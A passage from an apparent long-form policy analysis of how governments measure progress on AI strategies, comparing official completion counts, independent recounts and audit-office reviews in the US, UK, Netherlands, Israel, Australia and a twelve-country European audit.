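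The order had more to do with the three capacities than Clifford's plan did. It required the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training and safety tests, which is close to the definition of safety oversight. It also called for a recruitment drive, and by October 2024 the White House counted more than 250 AI specialists hired across government. It covered incident response in one field by requiring the health department to set up a programme to record clinical errors caused by AI.

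The reporting requirement shows how much work can remain after an item is marked complete. In January 2024 the White House reported that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to compel AI developers to report. The department did not propose a rule for regular reporting until September, and had not made it final when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The item was completed on time, but Commerce never gained a lasting power to require reports. That was largely the result of an election, which no scorecard could have predicted, but an agency that knew it might lose its powers within a year had good reason to finish the rule before then.

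### Reporting quantities instead

India has reported progress on its main AI programme mostly in quantities. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with seven areas of work, including computing power, datasets, skills and "Safe and Trusted AI". In October 2025 the government announced that the mission had secured about 38,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train and run AI models, against an initial target of 10,000. A completion count would have shown one finished item whether India had secured 10,000 or 38,000.

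Quantitative targets also have a weakness, because governments prefer to count what is easy to count, such as chips, rather than safety. Singapore's second national AI strategy, from December 2023, comes closer to measuring people. Alongside its 15 actions, it sets a target of 15,000 AI practitioners, about three times the number at the time. Few of these practitioners will test frontier models, but a similar target for evaluators would measure evaluation talent much better than an action item about hiring them.

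Canada published a 50-page national AI strategy in June 2026. Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* reported that opposition Conservatives and independent experts found it "very short on details". Without timelines, Canadians can't tell whether any part of the strategy is late. Despite its faults, the UK's list gave the public dates to hold ministers to. Many governments, including Canada's, offer less.

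The table compares the three governments that reported measurable progress.

| Government and programme | Total items | Number complete | Who judged | What counted as complete | Items on the three capacities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, AI Opportunities Action Plan (January 2026) | 50 | 38 | Departments, tracked by a DSIT unit | "Met", with no definition in the progress report | Five on a generous reading, none on incident response |
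| US, executive order on AI (October 2024) | More than 100 due in the first year | All | The agencies, reporting to the White House | Action finished by its deadline | Several, including developer reporting, hiring and tracking of clinical errors |
| India, IndiaAI Mission (October 2025) | Seven areas of work | No count; 38,000 processors against a target of 10,000 | The government | Quantity secured against a target | One area, Safe and Trusted AI |

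The UK's 76% and the White House's 100% are a poor basis for ranking the two governments because they were calculated differently. The White House counted only the tasks that had fallen due, while the UK divided by all 50. Counted the American way, the UK's rate could be as high as 90%, which would close most of the apparent gap. The tasks also differ in content, so the two lists are better evidence than the percentages of which government tried harder to build safety oversight.

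## Independent recounts of the same lists

Anyone with a government's list and an internet connection can recount the completed items. An independent recount removes one weakness of official scorecards, which is that officials grade their own work. Researchers have recounted American AI lists from both Trump administrations and the Biden administration. For Biden's list, they could confirm much less than the White House had reported.

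### America's AI Action Plan after one year

The Trump White House launched America's AI Action Plan in July 2025, with recommendations on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), a review by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, gives the status of 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026. Agencies had completed a public output for seven and partly implemented 54, and work was in progress on nine. The other 33 were "not publicly verifiable".

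The review requires public verification, so a recommendation earns credit only if people outside government can find evidence of progress, such as a published document, an open grant competition or a signed order. The rule is less strict about results. Each of the seven completed items produced an "administrative output", or artefact. The review also doesn't define the line between "in progress" and "partially implemented".

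The Wilson Center found that departments had the strongest record on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document or setting up a process, and a weaker one on those that depended on construction, money from Congress, cooperation between agencies, or deals with companies and foreign governments. For example, the Commerce Department set up a programme to export American AI systems and received 78 applications, but by late August it had not publicly named any priority packages. Two data-centre projects entered a federal fast-track for permits, but there is no evidence yet that permits arrive sooner. The Energy Department chose four federal sites for data centres, having identified 16 candidates three months before the plan existed.

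The method may exaggerate this pattern, because a search of government websites finds documents most easily. A team that learned to test models without publicising it would leave less of a trace than a strategy for testing them. This possible bias matters little for infrastructure, because a finished data centre is easy to find, but it matters more for safety.

The plan's safety items are hard to assess from public information. The Wilson Center counts published model evaluations by CAISI, the US government's model-testing body, as evidence that this function is working, though the public record does not show how agencies use the findings. On biosecurity, the plan called for stronger enforcement of screening by companies that make DNA to order, and a way for them to share information about suspicious customers. The reviewers found neither but noted that some of the work may not be public.

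### One data set, several headlines

The same four numbers support very different headlines.

| Headline | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 7 of 103 | On what share of the plan can the public see a finished output? |
| 59% | 61 of 103 | On what share can the public see at least partial implementation? |
| 68% | 70 of 103 | On what share can the public see any progress? |
| 87% | 61 of 70 | Where the public can see progress, how often has it gone beyond "in progress"? |

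All four figures are correct, so a minister could truthfully announce the last and an opponent the first. The 87% is the easiest to misread, because it leaves out the 33 recommendations that nobody outside government can check. Agencies can also raise it by disclosing less. If they had said nothing about the nine items in progress, the figure would have been 61 of 61, or 100%, with no extra work done, while the 59% would not have changed.

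A range would represent the completion rate more honestly. Assuming the reviewers marked the other 70 items correctly, the rate is 7% if agencies finished none of the 33 unverifiable items and 39% (40 of 103) if they finished all of them. By the same reasoning, the share at least partly implemented is between 59% and 91%.

The total of 103 is itself a judgement, because the plan does not number its recommendations and outsiders must decide where one ends and the next begins. An analyst writing for the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project, put the total at "more than 90". CSET, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, published a tracker that breaks the plan into provisions and lists who is responsible for each. Splitting a sentence with two tasks into two items changes the total and therefore every percentage based on it. The UK avoided this problem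 by numbering its 50 recommendations.

### Stanford's count of three earlier mandates

Researchers at Stanford University had applied a similar rule to earlier American AI policy. *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, covered two executive orders from Trump's first term and the AI in Government Act of 2020. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) later set out the method in full in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*.

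The researchers extracted every instruction that told a federal body it "shall" do something, and assessed 45 of them. They sorted these into tasks with a deadline, tasks without one, and continuing duties. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for evidence on each, and marked it as implemented, not implemented or not known. They interpreted ambiguous evidence in the agencies' favor.

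The paper marked 12 requirements (27%) as implemented, seven as not implemented and 26 as not known. (The main text gives 11 as implemented, but the percentage and the appendix both fit 12.) The abstract says "fewer than 40 percent", which is true but makes the result sound better than it was. With 26 unknowns, the true rate could have been anywhere from 27% to 84%.

The seven failures are more informative for safety than the overall rate. Agencies had not created a federal job category for AI specialists or estimated how many more AI staff the government needed. Both are early steps towards having staff who can evaluate AI.

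Lawrence and colleagues also checked one requirement across the whole government, that each agency publish an inventory of its uses of AI. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies, 76% had none, compared with 62% of the 125 with more than 400 employees and 47% of the 49 already known to use AI. The last group gives the fairest test, because the order didn't say whether an agency with no AI had to publish an empty inventory. For such an agency, a missing inventory could mean either compliance or neglect.

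Any count can miss differences in how fully agencies met a requirement. A second requirement was for agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI, and five of the 41 that the researchers examined had done so. Two departments counted equally toward that total, although the Energy Department wrote "None" in every section, while the health department listed 11 laws that gave it authority over AI, 32 sources of AI-related information it was already collecting and four regulatory actions it was planning.

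Lawrence and colleagues read the low totals as a sign of weak capacity, with too few experts, too few staff and too little committed leadership. They also allow that agencies may put little effort into orders they expect the next president to drop, since Trump signed one of the orders in December 2020, after losing the election. Another possibility they raise is that agencies neglect duties far from their main work.

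A low count is probably better evidence of weak capacity than a high count is of strong capacity. An agency that cannot list its own AI systems months after the deadline is unlikely to be good at overseeing them, unless it simply ignored the order. But an agency can meet the deadline either by doing the work properly or by writing "None" in every box. Lawrence and colleagues call publicly verifiable steps "proxies" for preparedness and warn, in line with Goodhart's law, that they become unreliable once treated as ends in themselves.

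### Rechecking the White House's perfect score

Stanford researchers divided President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI into 150 requirements and published a tracker of their status. Separate columns showed what the White House said, what the responsible agency said, and what outsiders could verify, so readers could see where the accounts differed.

The White House reported that agencies had completed every action due within 90 days of the AI executive order. Its fact sheet listed 29 completed actions. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) matches these to 31 requirements, 21 of which were due by then. It marks 11 of the 21 as implemented and eight as in progress; the other two could not be verified.

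Stanford published two different rates for this result. The 2024 article reported a 90% success rate, counting the items in progress. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, a later overview, gave 52%, counting only the 11. At 180 days, the researchers confirmed 49 (71%) of the 69 requirements that the White House had claimed as complete.

The gap does not prove that the White House was wrong. One unverified claim concerned a Transportation Department working group on AI, which may well have met even though the researchers found nothing about it beyond the fact sheet. Many of the other disagreements were about definitions, because Stanford counted both half-finished tasks and those that needed continuing action as "in progress".

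Stanford HAI also disagreed with the White House that the requirement for developers to report on their most powerful models was complete. It marked the requirement as in progress in its tracker because the Commerce Department had not said which companies had to comply and would need to keep collecting and assessing their reports. Commerce never completed a permanent rule, so "in progress" turned out to be the better description.

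The two Stanford studies also allow a rough comparison between administrations. In the 2022 study, agencies had implemented seven of the 26 requirements whose deadlines had passed, or 27%, even though most had been overdue for months or years. In 2024 the figure was 11 of 21, or 52%, less than two weeks after the 90-day deadline. Stanford HAI attributed the improvement to clearer tasks, named owners and better public reporting. Some of the improvement may come from the reporting alone, since an agency that publishes more will look more productive in a count based on public evidence.

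### What became of the requirements

In October 2024 Axios (2024) quoted Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying it "won't make sense" for the next president to discard the work and start again. Trump revoked the order within three months, and the Stanford team stopped updating its tracker, which had last recorded changes in June 2024. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the White House budget office then issued two new memoranda on how agencies should use and buy AI.

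Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) examined whether agencies had appointed chief AI officers and published plans for complying with Biden's rules, and found that they had made significant progress. The order was revoked three days after the paper came out and the rules did not last, so this favourable recount was out of date almost at once.

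The AI inventories lasted longer, probably because Congress had written them into the 2023 defence authorisation act. Brookings (2026), a study by the Washington think tank, found that publicly reported AI uses grew fivefold between 2023 and 2025, to more than 3,600 at 41 agencies. Some of that growth must have come from new AI systems and some from better reporting, but the inventories alone don't show how much came from each.

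### How agencies replied

Stanford's researchers say that Congress responded to the 2022 study, and to press coverage, with hearings and requests for regular updates. At least eight agencies later published an inventory or an explanation. In August 2023, according to FedScoop's *OMB acknowledges issues with process for inventorying AI use cases*, the White House budget office said it was working with agencies to "address issues with reporting". The office also clarified that agencies without AI must post a statement saying so, which settled one of the ambiguities the researchers had identified. The National Archives did not promise to publish its inventory until a reporter asked about it.

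The White House did not respond to questions for an earlier FedScoop article, *The government is struggling to track its AI. And that's a problem*. The budget office did not immediately comment to FedScoop on the 2025 study.

Published inventories were not always accurate. The Small Business Administration, one of the agencies that responded after the study, reported in May 2023 that it had found no uses of AI. That same month, its website carried an announcement about using AI to vet loan applications. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the first phase had covered only tools for internal efficiency. The inventory for the Transportation Security Administration listed a COVID-19 risk algorithm but left out the agency's facial recognition programme.

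Auditors found similar gaps. MeriTalk, a federal technology news site, reported that the GAO told 15 agencies in late 2023 to correct their inventories. According to FedScoop, the auditors counted 375 public uses of AI at NASA, while the government's consolidated list had 33. The Stanford study had counted NASA as meeting the requirement.

### Where public verification goes wrong

Secrecy is the most serious problem for anyone interested in safety. Biden's order required agencies to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water systems, and the Department of Homeland Security did not release the details. Stanford's researchers accepted that publication could endanger national security, and that even a list of agencies with unfinished assessments might reveal who was unprepared. A recount based on public evidence is therefore likely to be least reliable on some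 of the items that matter most. Stanford and the Wilson Center both marked these items as unknown, which is better than marking them as undone, but dividing the verified items by the total treats the two the same way.

Coders can also disagree, and small disagreements matter when most items sit near a boundary. If a second reader of the Wilson Center's list moved just five of the 54 partly implemented items into the completed group, the completion rate would rise from 7% to 12%. The usual safeguard is for two people to mark the list separately and publish how often they agreed, adjusted for luck. The standard adjustment, Cohen's kappa, is

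κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two people who assigned the Wilson Center's four labels at random, in the proportions it reported, would agree on about 39% of items. If two real coders agreed on 80%, kappa, which adjusts for this, would be about 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That would be respectable, though weaker agreement than the 80% suggests.

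Reviewers' own politics can also affect a recount. The Wilson Center's reviewers write that the plan "rightly" treats AI as a whole ecosystem, and they blame slow construction on the general difficulty of building in America rather than on the administration. Stanford's researchers were severe about agencies' work on Trump's orders and warm about Biden's. Their figures support that difference, and they favoured agencies in doubtful cases on both lists. The best protection against bias is to publish the mark for each item, as the Stanford team did, so that sceptical readers can change the marks they think are wrong and recalculate.

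A recount also leaves out whatever the original list omitted, and it usually weights every item equally, as Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge theirs does. Recounts are good for finding claims that lack evidence, but they do not test whether the thing claimed works.

### Britain's 38 of 50

British commentators, including Li, have mostly argued about how to interpret the number. Lewis Silkin used the official marks for its report card instead of making its own. An industry commentary on Wired-Gov, a public-sector news site, says that success will depend less on actions "completed on paper" than on whether organisations use AI at scale.

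A proper recount would not be difficult, since the plan has only 50 items and the UK government publishes a status for each. Two people could mark every item twice, once against what Clifford asked for and once against what ministers promised in reply, using only evidence from outside the dashboard. An item's two marks would be most likely to differ for the 20 items on which ministers promised only an update or further details.

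## Audit office reviews across countries

A recount from public evidence can only use what is on the public record. National audit offices can go further because government bodies have to answer them. Besides checking accounts, they carry out performance audits, which assess whether a policy has its intended effect and whether government works efficiently, as the Netherlands Court of Audit explained in *Findings from the focus investigation on the use of AI* (2024). For these audits, they can demand internal papers, interview the officials in charge and put the same questions to many departments at once.

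These powers matter most for failures that leave no public trace. An online search would show that the US Defense Department had a council on responsible AI, but only someone who could question the officials running it was likely to learn that it had stopped meeting.

Auditors still depend on officials for many of their figures, which they collect through interviews and questionnaires. A department that doesn't know how many AI systems it runs can't tell an auditor. Audits also often take more than a year, which is a long time in AI. And auditors tend to examine areas where they or legislators suspect trouble, so their reports are not a representative sample of how governments perform.

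### Responsible AI at the Pentagon

The most detailed recent audit is GAO's *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (2026), which examines how the US Defense Department was implementing and overseeing its guidance on responsible AI. The department uses that term for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy, which it also expects to speed up their adoption. The US Senate prompted the audit, and GAO published it on 14 October after two years of work.

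The programme was well developed on paper. The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, turned them into six priorities in 2021, and in 2022 published a plan with 64 "lines of effort", each assigned to an office. One of the first that officials completed required the military services and agencies to name or hire people to lead on responsible AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's account of the audit, reports that by April 2026 the department's records showed 29 of the 64 as incomplete. If the department had finished the other 35, its completion rate was 55% four years after it published the plan.

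The office running the programme was in worse shape than that figure suggests. A 2023 memo had authorised ten posts for it, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the office had filled three, as *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reported. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. In August 2025 the department had moved the chief digital and AI officer, who oversees the programme, down one level, from reporting to the deputy secretary of defence to reporting to an under secretary.

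The council was meant to make up for a small central office by letting the services solve problems together. It was set up in May 2021, but officials acknowledged that it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which they blamed on competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials in four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration could have helped with. Air Force officials, for example, had trouble getting examples of good practice from elsewhere while building their own governance structure. The council has met since, but it has no charter defining its duties or how often it should meet, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

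GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, Navy and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI use. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The answers, as EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported them, were better on structure than on practice:

| What the ten respondents told GAO about their AI use | Number |
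|---|---|
| They had taken at least one step on governance | 10 |
| They had set up oversight bodies in guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| They had taken steps in guidance to set up oversight activities | 7 |
| They would monitor the system's outputs continuously | 7 |
| They had identified operational risks | 6 |
| No requirement for the system matched the department's responsible AI priorities | 4 |

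The three who did not promise continuous monitoring said they didn't know whether it would happen. This is worrying because they were chosen to speak for a system, though the decision may have belonged to another office.

GAO made clear that its ten cases cannot be used to describe the whole department. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was higher. GAO did not choose the ten at random, and even in a random sample, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Most of the answers date from the summer of 2025, when the council was not meeting, although GAO updated its case summaries to March 2026.

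In an email, the Defense Department accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staffing shortage, but neither has a completion date. The department had agreed to similar recommendations before. In a 2023 report on the department's AI workforce, GAO found that the department could not fully identify who worked on AI or which posts needed AI skills, and made three recommendations. Because earlier recommendations on the workforce and on collaboration were still open in May 2026, GAO took the stronger step of suggesting that Congress consider ordering the department to carry them out.

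The Pentagon's priorities also changed during GAO's review. Its January 2026 strategy called for an "AI first" fighting force and directed the use of models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. So the auditors were measuring progress on a 2022 plan whose responsible officials had since been given different priorities. Some of the 29 unfinished tasks may never be finished, and a completion rate can't distinguish those that officials neglected from those they no longer wanted.

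### Civilian agencies in Washington

GAO found much better results when it checked tasks from President Biden's AI order. In September 2024 it reported that agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the management and hiring requirements it reviewed, which had been due by the end of that March. This is good evidence for the White House's claims of perfect completion, at least for these items. Most were tasks officials could finish in a few months, such as convening a task force on AI talent. The audit confirmed that agencies had completed them but did not show that the government had got better at hiring.

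GAO's 2025 report on federal AI requirements covered only those that applied across government and still had something due. This was a sensible way to tell agencies what they had to do, but it left out every finished task, so the report could not show whether completed work had lasted. GAO also used laws, executive orders and charters to list the groups that oversee or advise on federal AI. These documents can establish a group's purpose, but not whether it meets.

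Meanwhile, the number of AI uses in 11 federal agencies' published inventories rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). If an agency's AI uses grew at that rate and it hired no new specialists, it would have had roughly half as much expert time for each use, even if it had completed every task the White House gave it.

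One smaller finding concerns a repository that was built but that some agencies were not prepared to use. The White House budget office told agencies to share what they learn from buying AI, including useful contract terms, through an online repository built by the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing. GAO's *Agencies are failing to learn AI acquisition lessons* reports that officials at four agencies, including the GSA itself, were not prepared to do so because their own policies did not require them to collect lessons.

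### Britain

The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits UK central government, looked at AI in March 2024, ten months before the government published its 50 recommendations. Of the 87 public bodies it surveyed, 37% had deployed AI and 21% had a strategy for it. A year later Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which follows up the NAO's work, reported that about half the digital and data jobs the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. It also found only 33 entries in the public register where departments are supposed to describe the algorithms they use. These figures are old, but they are the closest thing Britain has to an audited starting point for the plan.

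More recent evidence comes from MPs. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (June 2026) examined the government's plans for digital public services, which include AI. The committee is not an audit office, and it relied on five hearings, written submissions and its earlier work on data security. But it could question the officials in charge, including a director-general at DSIT who described "serious fragmentation" in digital spending across departments.

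The committee found that the government had a vision but no detailed, measurable plan. The government published a blueprint in January 2025 and later a "roadmap", which MPs thought would have been much better with overall metrics for assessing delivery. The public sector spends over £26 billion a year on digital technology and employs nearly 100,000 digital and data professionals, but the data on that spending were too poor for ministers to make informed decisions. The committee also wanted more of the right people and more technical skill among senior leaders.

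The MPs were especially critical of hype, such as the government's claim that digitisation could save £45 billion a year. They argued that such figures confuse and demoralise civil servants and lead them to believe that optimism is rewarded more than honesty. This is related to Goodhart's law, because staff who believe that ministers want good news have a reason to mark doubtful items as complete, even if nobody asks them to.

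The government had two months to respond, but Burnham abolished DSIT, the department that most of the inquiry concerned, before the deadline. The committee's complaint about the lack of metrics still applies, because moving teams between departments does not create metrics.

### Brussels, The Hague and Paris

The European Court of Auditors, which audits the European Union's spending, asked whether the European Commission had helped to build a strong AI sector. According to Pingen's *European Court of Auditors' Special Report on EU Efforts* (2024), the auditors assessed how the Commission coordinated the EU's AI plans of 2018 and 2021, its regulatory reforms, and the research and deployment projects it funded. The EU underspent on AI by €600 million because of the late start of its main research programme in 2021, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due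 to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024). The auditors also criticised the Commission for lacking an accurate overview of the AI projects it had funded and failing to check on projects after they ended.

In their joint reply, the Council of the EU's *European Court of Auditors Special Report No 08/2024* (2024), the governments of the member states agreed that the EU needed measurable targets and indicators, but added that these should not create extra burdens for the people running the projects. The worry is reasonable, given that a large Indian school programme ended up producing mainly paperwork, but it also gives officials an easy excuse to measure as little as possible.

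For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked only what AI the central government was using and whether it knew the risks. The 70 organisations it surveyed listed 433 systems in use, under trial or abandoned. They said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems. For 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system was meeting expectations, sometimes because nobody had set a goal beforehand.

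The Netherlands already had a public Algorithm Register, which a government could easily mark as complete, but it contained only 5% of the 433 systems, or about 22. That is a slightly harsh measure of coverage, because the total includes 167 experiments and 141 systems that organisations had stopped using. Even if all 22 registered systems were among the remaining 125 or so, the register would have covered fewer than one in five of them.

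The auditors also noticed a perverse incentive to classify systems as low risk, because the EU's AI law will impose extra conditions on systems that could do serious harm. Most of the systems were labelled "minimal risk". The label was right for many of them, since about two-thirds mainly served internal processes such as converting speech to text, but a scorecard that reported the share of low-risk systems would rely on the organisations' own classifications.

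The Dutch review found that organisations had stopped using 141 systems, 82 of which had performed as expected or better. They dropped some of these because they lacked the staff or resources to develop them further. A count of completed pilots would still include a pilot that worked and was then dropped.

The Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, was kinder in its November 2025 report, *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*. In the subtitle, it urged the government to consolidate the successes of its AI policy and widen its scope. Valentin soon used the report to challenge the government in *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the minister for AI that contrasted the government's announcements, including a figure of €109 billion, with the Cour's findings.

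In a second French review, three government inspectorates reported in April 2026 on AI in the public administration. Garcia-Gonzalez, El Issami and colleagues (2026) estimated that "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use on their own initiative and outside any rules, could involve up to 40% of public employees. They took this partly as a good sign because it showed an appetite for AI. But it also makes AI harder to oversee, since official inventories and registers are likely to miss tools that employees use without telling anyone.

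### Israel

Most of these countries did not complete their lists of recommendations, but Israel's government never approved a full list. Israel's State Comptroller (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence – National Preparedness*, examined six government bodies between June 2023 and March 2024 and traced events since the prime minister asked for a national plan in 2018. Hundreds of volunteer experts spent about two years on a plan that would have cost 10 billion shekels, but no authorised government forum ever discussed it. A second committee proposed a smaller programme, and the government funded about a fifth of it, in two phases.

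The auditors also found that by the end of the first phase, in December 2023, the responsible bodies had committed 220 million of the 550 million shekels approved, or 40%.

| First-phase budget, 2021–2023 | Approved (million shekels) | Committed (million shekels) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputing | 270 | 30 | 11% |
| Hebrew and Arabic language processing | 180 | 138 | 76% |
| Training and recruiting people | 62 | 34 | 55% |
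| Whole phase, including other items | 550 | 220 | 40% |

Even the 40% figure overstates spending, because the State Comptroller counted signed agreements as money used, although tens of millions of shekels in those agreements remained unspent. Language processing has the highest share in the table, at 76%, but this includes a 37 million shekel contract for a Hebrew and Arabic language model, which the defence research directorate signed on 31 December 2023, the last day of the phase. Without that contract, the share falls to 56%. Officials can meet a spending target at the last minute, just as they can a recommendation, although budget figures seem more reliable than a count of "met" recommendations.

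Results on talent were poor. The committee had recommended about 1,000 scholarships, but the universities' funding body awarded about 50. The funding body spent none of the 44 million shekels set aside for recruiting academics and supporting their research, and it had no accurate figure for how many AI researchers the country had. The second phase started late. The government approved it in February 2023, but the partners did not sign an agreement until September 2024.

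The State Comptroller's main recommendation was a national plan with milestones, a named body for each action, deadlines, a budget and regular evaluation. This would give Israel something like the UK's list of 50. Israel's case is probably the best argument for counting in any of these audits, because without an approved plan no one was clearly late, and a change of government in 2022 was enough for the responsible ministry to let the work drop.

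Israel has since taken some of the steps. In September 2025 the government ordered the creation of a national AI headquarters in the prime minister's office. A 2026 follow-up from the comptroller, reported by The Jerusalem Post, covered 70 ministries, hospitals, city governments and other public bodies. Training had spread, with 72% running AI courses for staff, and 63% had someone coordinating AI work. But only 18% had adopted a policy or strategy for using AI, and 68% of the 144 projects at these bodies were still in development or pilots. The country still had no approved long-term plan when the auditors finished, though the new headquarters may yet produce one.

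### Australia

The Australian auditors who had examined how the Defence department counted its recommendations later audited the tax office's use of AI, and in a 2025 report they judged its arrangements for governing AI only partly effective. The tax office had policies on data ethics, but most of the AI models it was using had no completed ethics assessment. It agreed to improve. This audit is more useful than a survey because the auditors compared a written rule with the file for each model, which an outsider can't do.

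### Twelve countries, one questionnaire

National audits are hard to compare because they cover different questions. EUROSAI, the association of European audit offices, tried to solve this problem by having 12 of its members use a shared set of more than 92 questions between May 2024 and December 2025. Israel's comptroller led the project, and the other participants included the audit offices of Switzerland, France, Albania and North Macedonia.

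EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) found that every country that answered had a body responsible for overseeing AI regulation, but only half had published guidelines for AI in government. Three-quarters had guidance on ethical problems such as bias, but only 22% required developers of public-sector AI to test for bias before deployment, and 30% had mandatory security protocols and training for staff on AI projects. The auditors concluded that institutions were more developed than operational guidance, and that ethics often stayed at the level of principle.

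The percentages come from few countries, and the number varies because not every audit office could answer every question. The 22% figure is two countries out of nine and the 30% figure is three out of ten, so one different answer would change either by about ten percentage points. The direction of the gap is more reliable than its size because the gap runs the same way on several unrelated questions.

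Every country was short of evaluation talent and reported having too few AI experts. One noted that the specialists needed to apply the EU's AI law expect more than a civil service salary. Spending did not necessarily address these shortages. Where governments broke down their AI budgets, computing infrastructure usually took the largest share, while regulation and governance got small amounts if they appeared at all. Fewer than half of the countries had a clearly defined AI budget, which makes it hard for auditors, and harder for citizens, to find out what governments spend on safety.

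Six audit offices answered a question about cybersecurity incidents in AI projects over the past year, and six did not. Five of the six that answered reported none. The sixth reported one, in which someone found that a chatbot could be knocked offline and tried to manipulate it with hidden instructions. The chatbot was not yet in use, and staff fixed it. The other five countries may have had no incidents because they had few large AI systems to attack. But most governments that answered the question on security protocols had no mandatory ones. A government without trained staff or a duty to report would probably also record zero, so the one country that reported an incident may have been the best prepared.

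The national offices drew different lessons from the project. In *International audit* (2026), the National Audit Office of Lithuania stressed a shortage of specialists and unresolved security issues. In *The public sector of Latvia faces similar challenges in implementing artificial intelligence* (2026), the State Audit Office of Latvia blamed a lack of clearly defined goals and benefits, while noting that Latvia was level with the other countries. The National Audit Office of Estonia also described its government as fairly similar to the rest. Every country in the group is short of experts, so being level with the others does not mean a government is well prepared.

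### How often were the steps taken and the capacity missing?

The table sorts nine of these reviews by whether auditors, or in one case MPs, found the formal steps in place and whether they found the capacity those steps were meant to produce. Capacity here mostly means a government's ability to manage its own AI.

| Review | Formal steps | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department, 2026 | Mostly taken: principles, plan, council, 35 of 64 tasks | Missing: 3 of 10 posts filled, council lapsed |
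| US agencies, Biden order, 2024 | Taken: all 13 requirements | Not tested |
| US agencies' AI purchasing | Taken: guidance and a repository | Missing: four agencies not ready to contribute |
| UK digital government, 2026 | Partly taken: blueprint and roadmap, no metrics | Missing: weak spending data, too few skilled people |
| EU AI plans, 2024 | Taken: two plans and funding | Partly missing: no accurate overview of projects |
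| Netherlands, 2024 | Taken: a public register | Missing: most systems had no weighing of risk |
| Israel, 2024 | Not taken: no approved plan | Partly missing: little computing, too few researchers |
| Australian tax office, 2025 | Taken: data ethics policies | Partly missing: most models had no completed assessment |
| Twelve European countries, 2026 | Taken: an oversight body in each country that answered | Partly missing: few mandatory checks, too few experts |

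In seven of the nine reviews, officials had taken at least some of the formal steps, but the capacity was wholly or partly missing. In Israel, both were lacking. In GAO's review of Biden's executive order on AI, the steps were complete, but no one tested the capacity.

Selection explains some of this pattern, because reports that find a department did its job well are less likely to be written or noticed. The sorting also involves judgement. Someone else might move the EU into a more favourable group, since a funder can support good research without keeping a tidy list of it. French policy might belong among the successes if its subtitle describes the report accurately. None of these audits compares governments that finished most of their lists with governments that finished few, so they can't show whether a higher completion rate goes with more capacity.

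The audits confirm that a government can have a formal plan without the capacity to carry it out. Israel, the only one of these governments without an approved plan, was also short of researchers and computing power. This fits the idea that formal steps are necessary but not enough, though one country is thin evidence, especially as Israel's technology industry is strong.

The Israeli comptroller asked for milestones, the European auditors for indicators and the British MPs for metrics, while GAO asked for a charter and more staff. None of them recommended giving up on lists or measurement, but they objected to counting the wrong things or not counting at all. GAO's figure of three posts filled out of ten is also a simple count, and it is more informative about the Pentagon's programme than the figure of 35 tasks out of 64.

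### The audits nobody has done

All nine reviews concern how governments use, buy, fund or plan for AI. None assesses whether a government could find dangers in a new frontier model and make the developer fix them. Even EUROSAI's nine topics, which include budgets, data sharing and language technology, do not cover oversight of the companies that build the most powerful systems.

One reason is that auditors examine public spending, and AI developers are private companies. Another is that the bodies that test their models are new and small compared with a defence ministry. But those bodies also spend public money, and AISI's funding has grown by half since 2025. An auditor could ask AISI or CAISI how long a test takes, which models it did not get to see before release, and what developers did with the findings. Some answers would have to stay secret, as in defence audits, but the auditors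 would still know them.

Until that happens, evidence about government's own AI has to stand in for evidence about safety oversight. Managing government AI and overseeing AI safety both require people who understand the technology, and all 12 countries in the European project were short of them. However, a minister can order a department to register its algorithms, but usually has to persuade a developer to open up a model. In a small example from the Pentagon survey, an Air Force respondent told GAO that the companies supplying its AI did not reveal enough about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models, even though the Air Force has one of the largest budgets in the world.

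## What it takes for an auditor to close a recommendation

Many audit reports end with recommendations, and the audit office then tracks whether the government body carried them out, a procedure called audit follow-up. The resulting completion rates look much like the UK's 76%, but someone outside the responsible department has usually asked for proof. That ought to make them a better guide to capacity, though how much better depends on what the auditor accepts as proof.

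### GAO's rules and its rate

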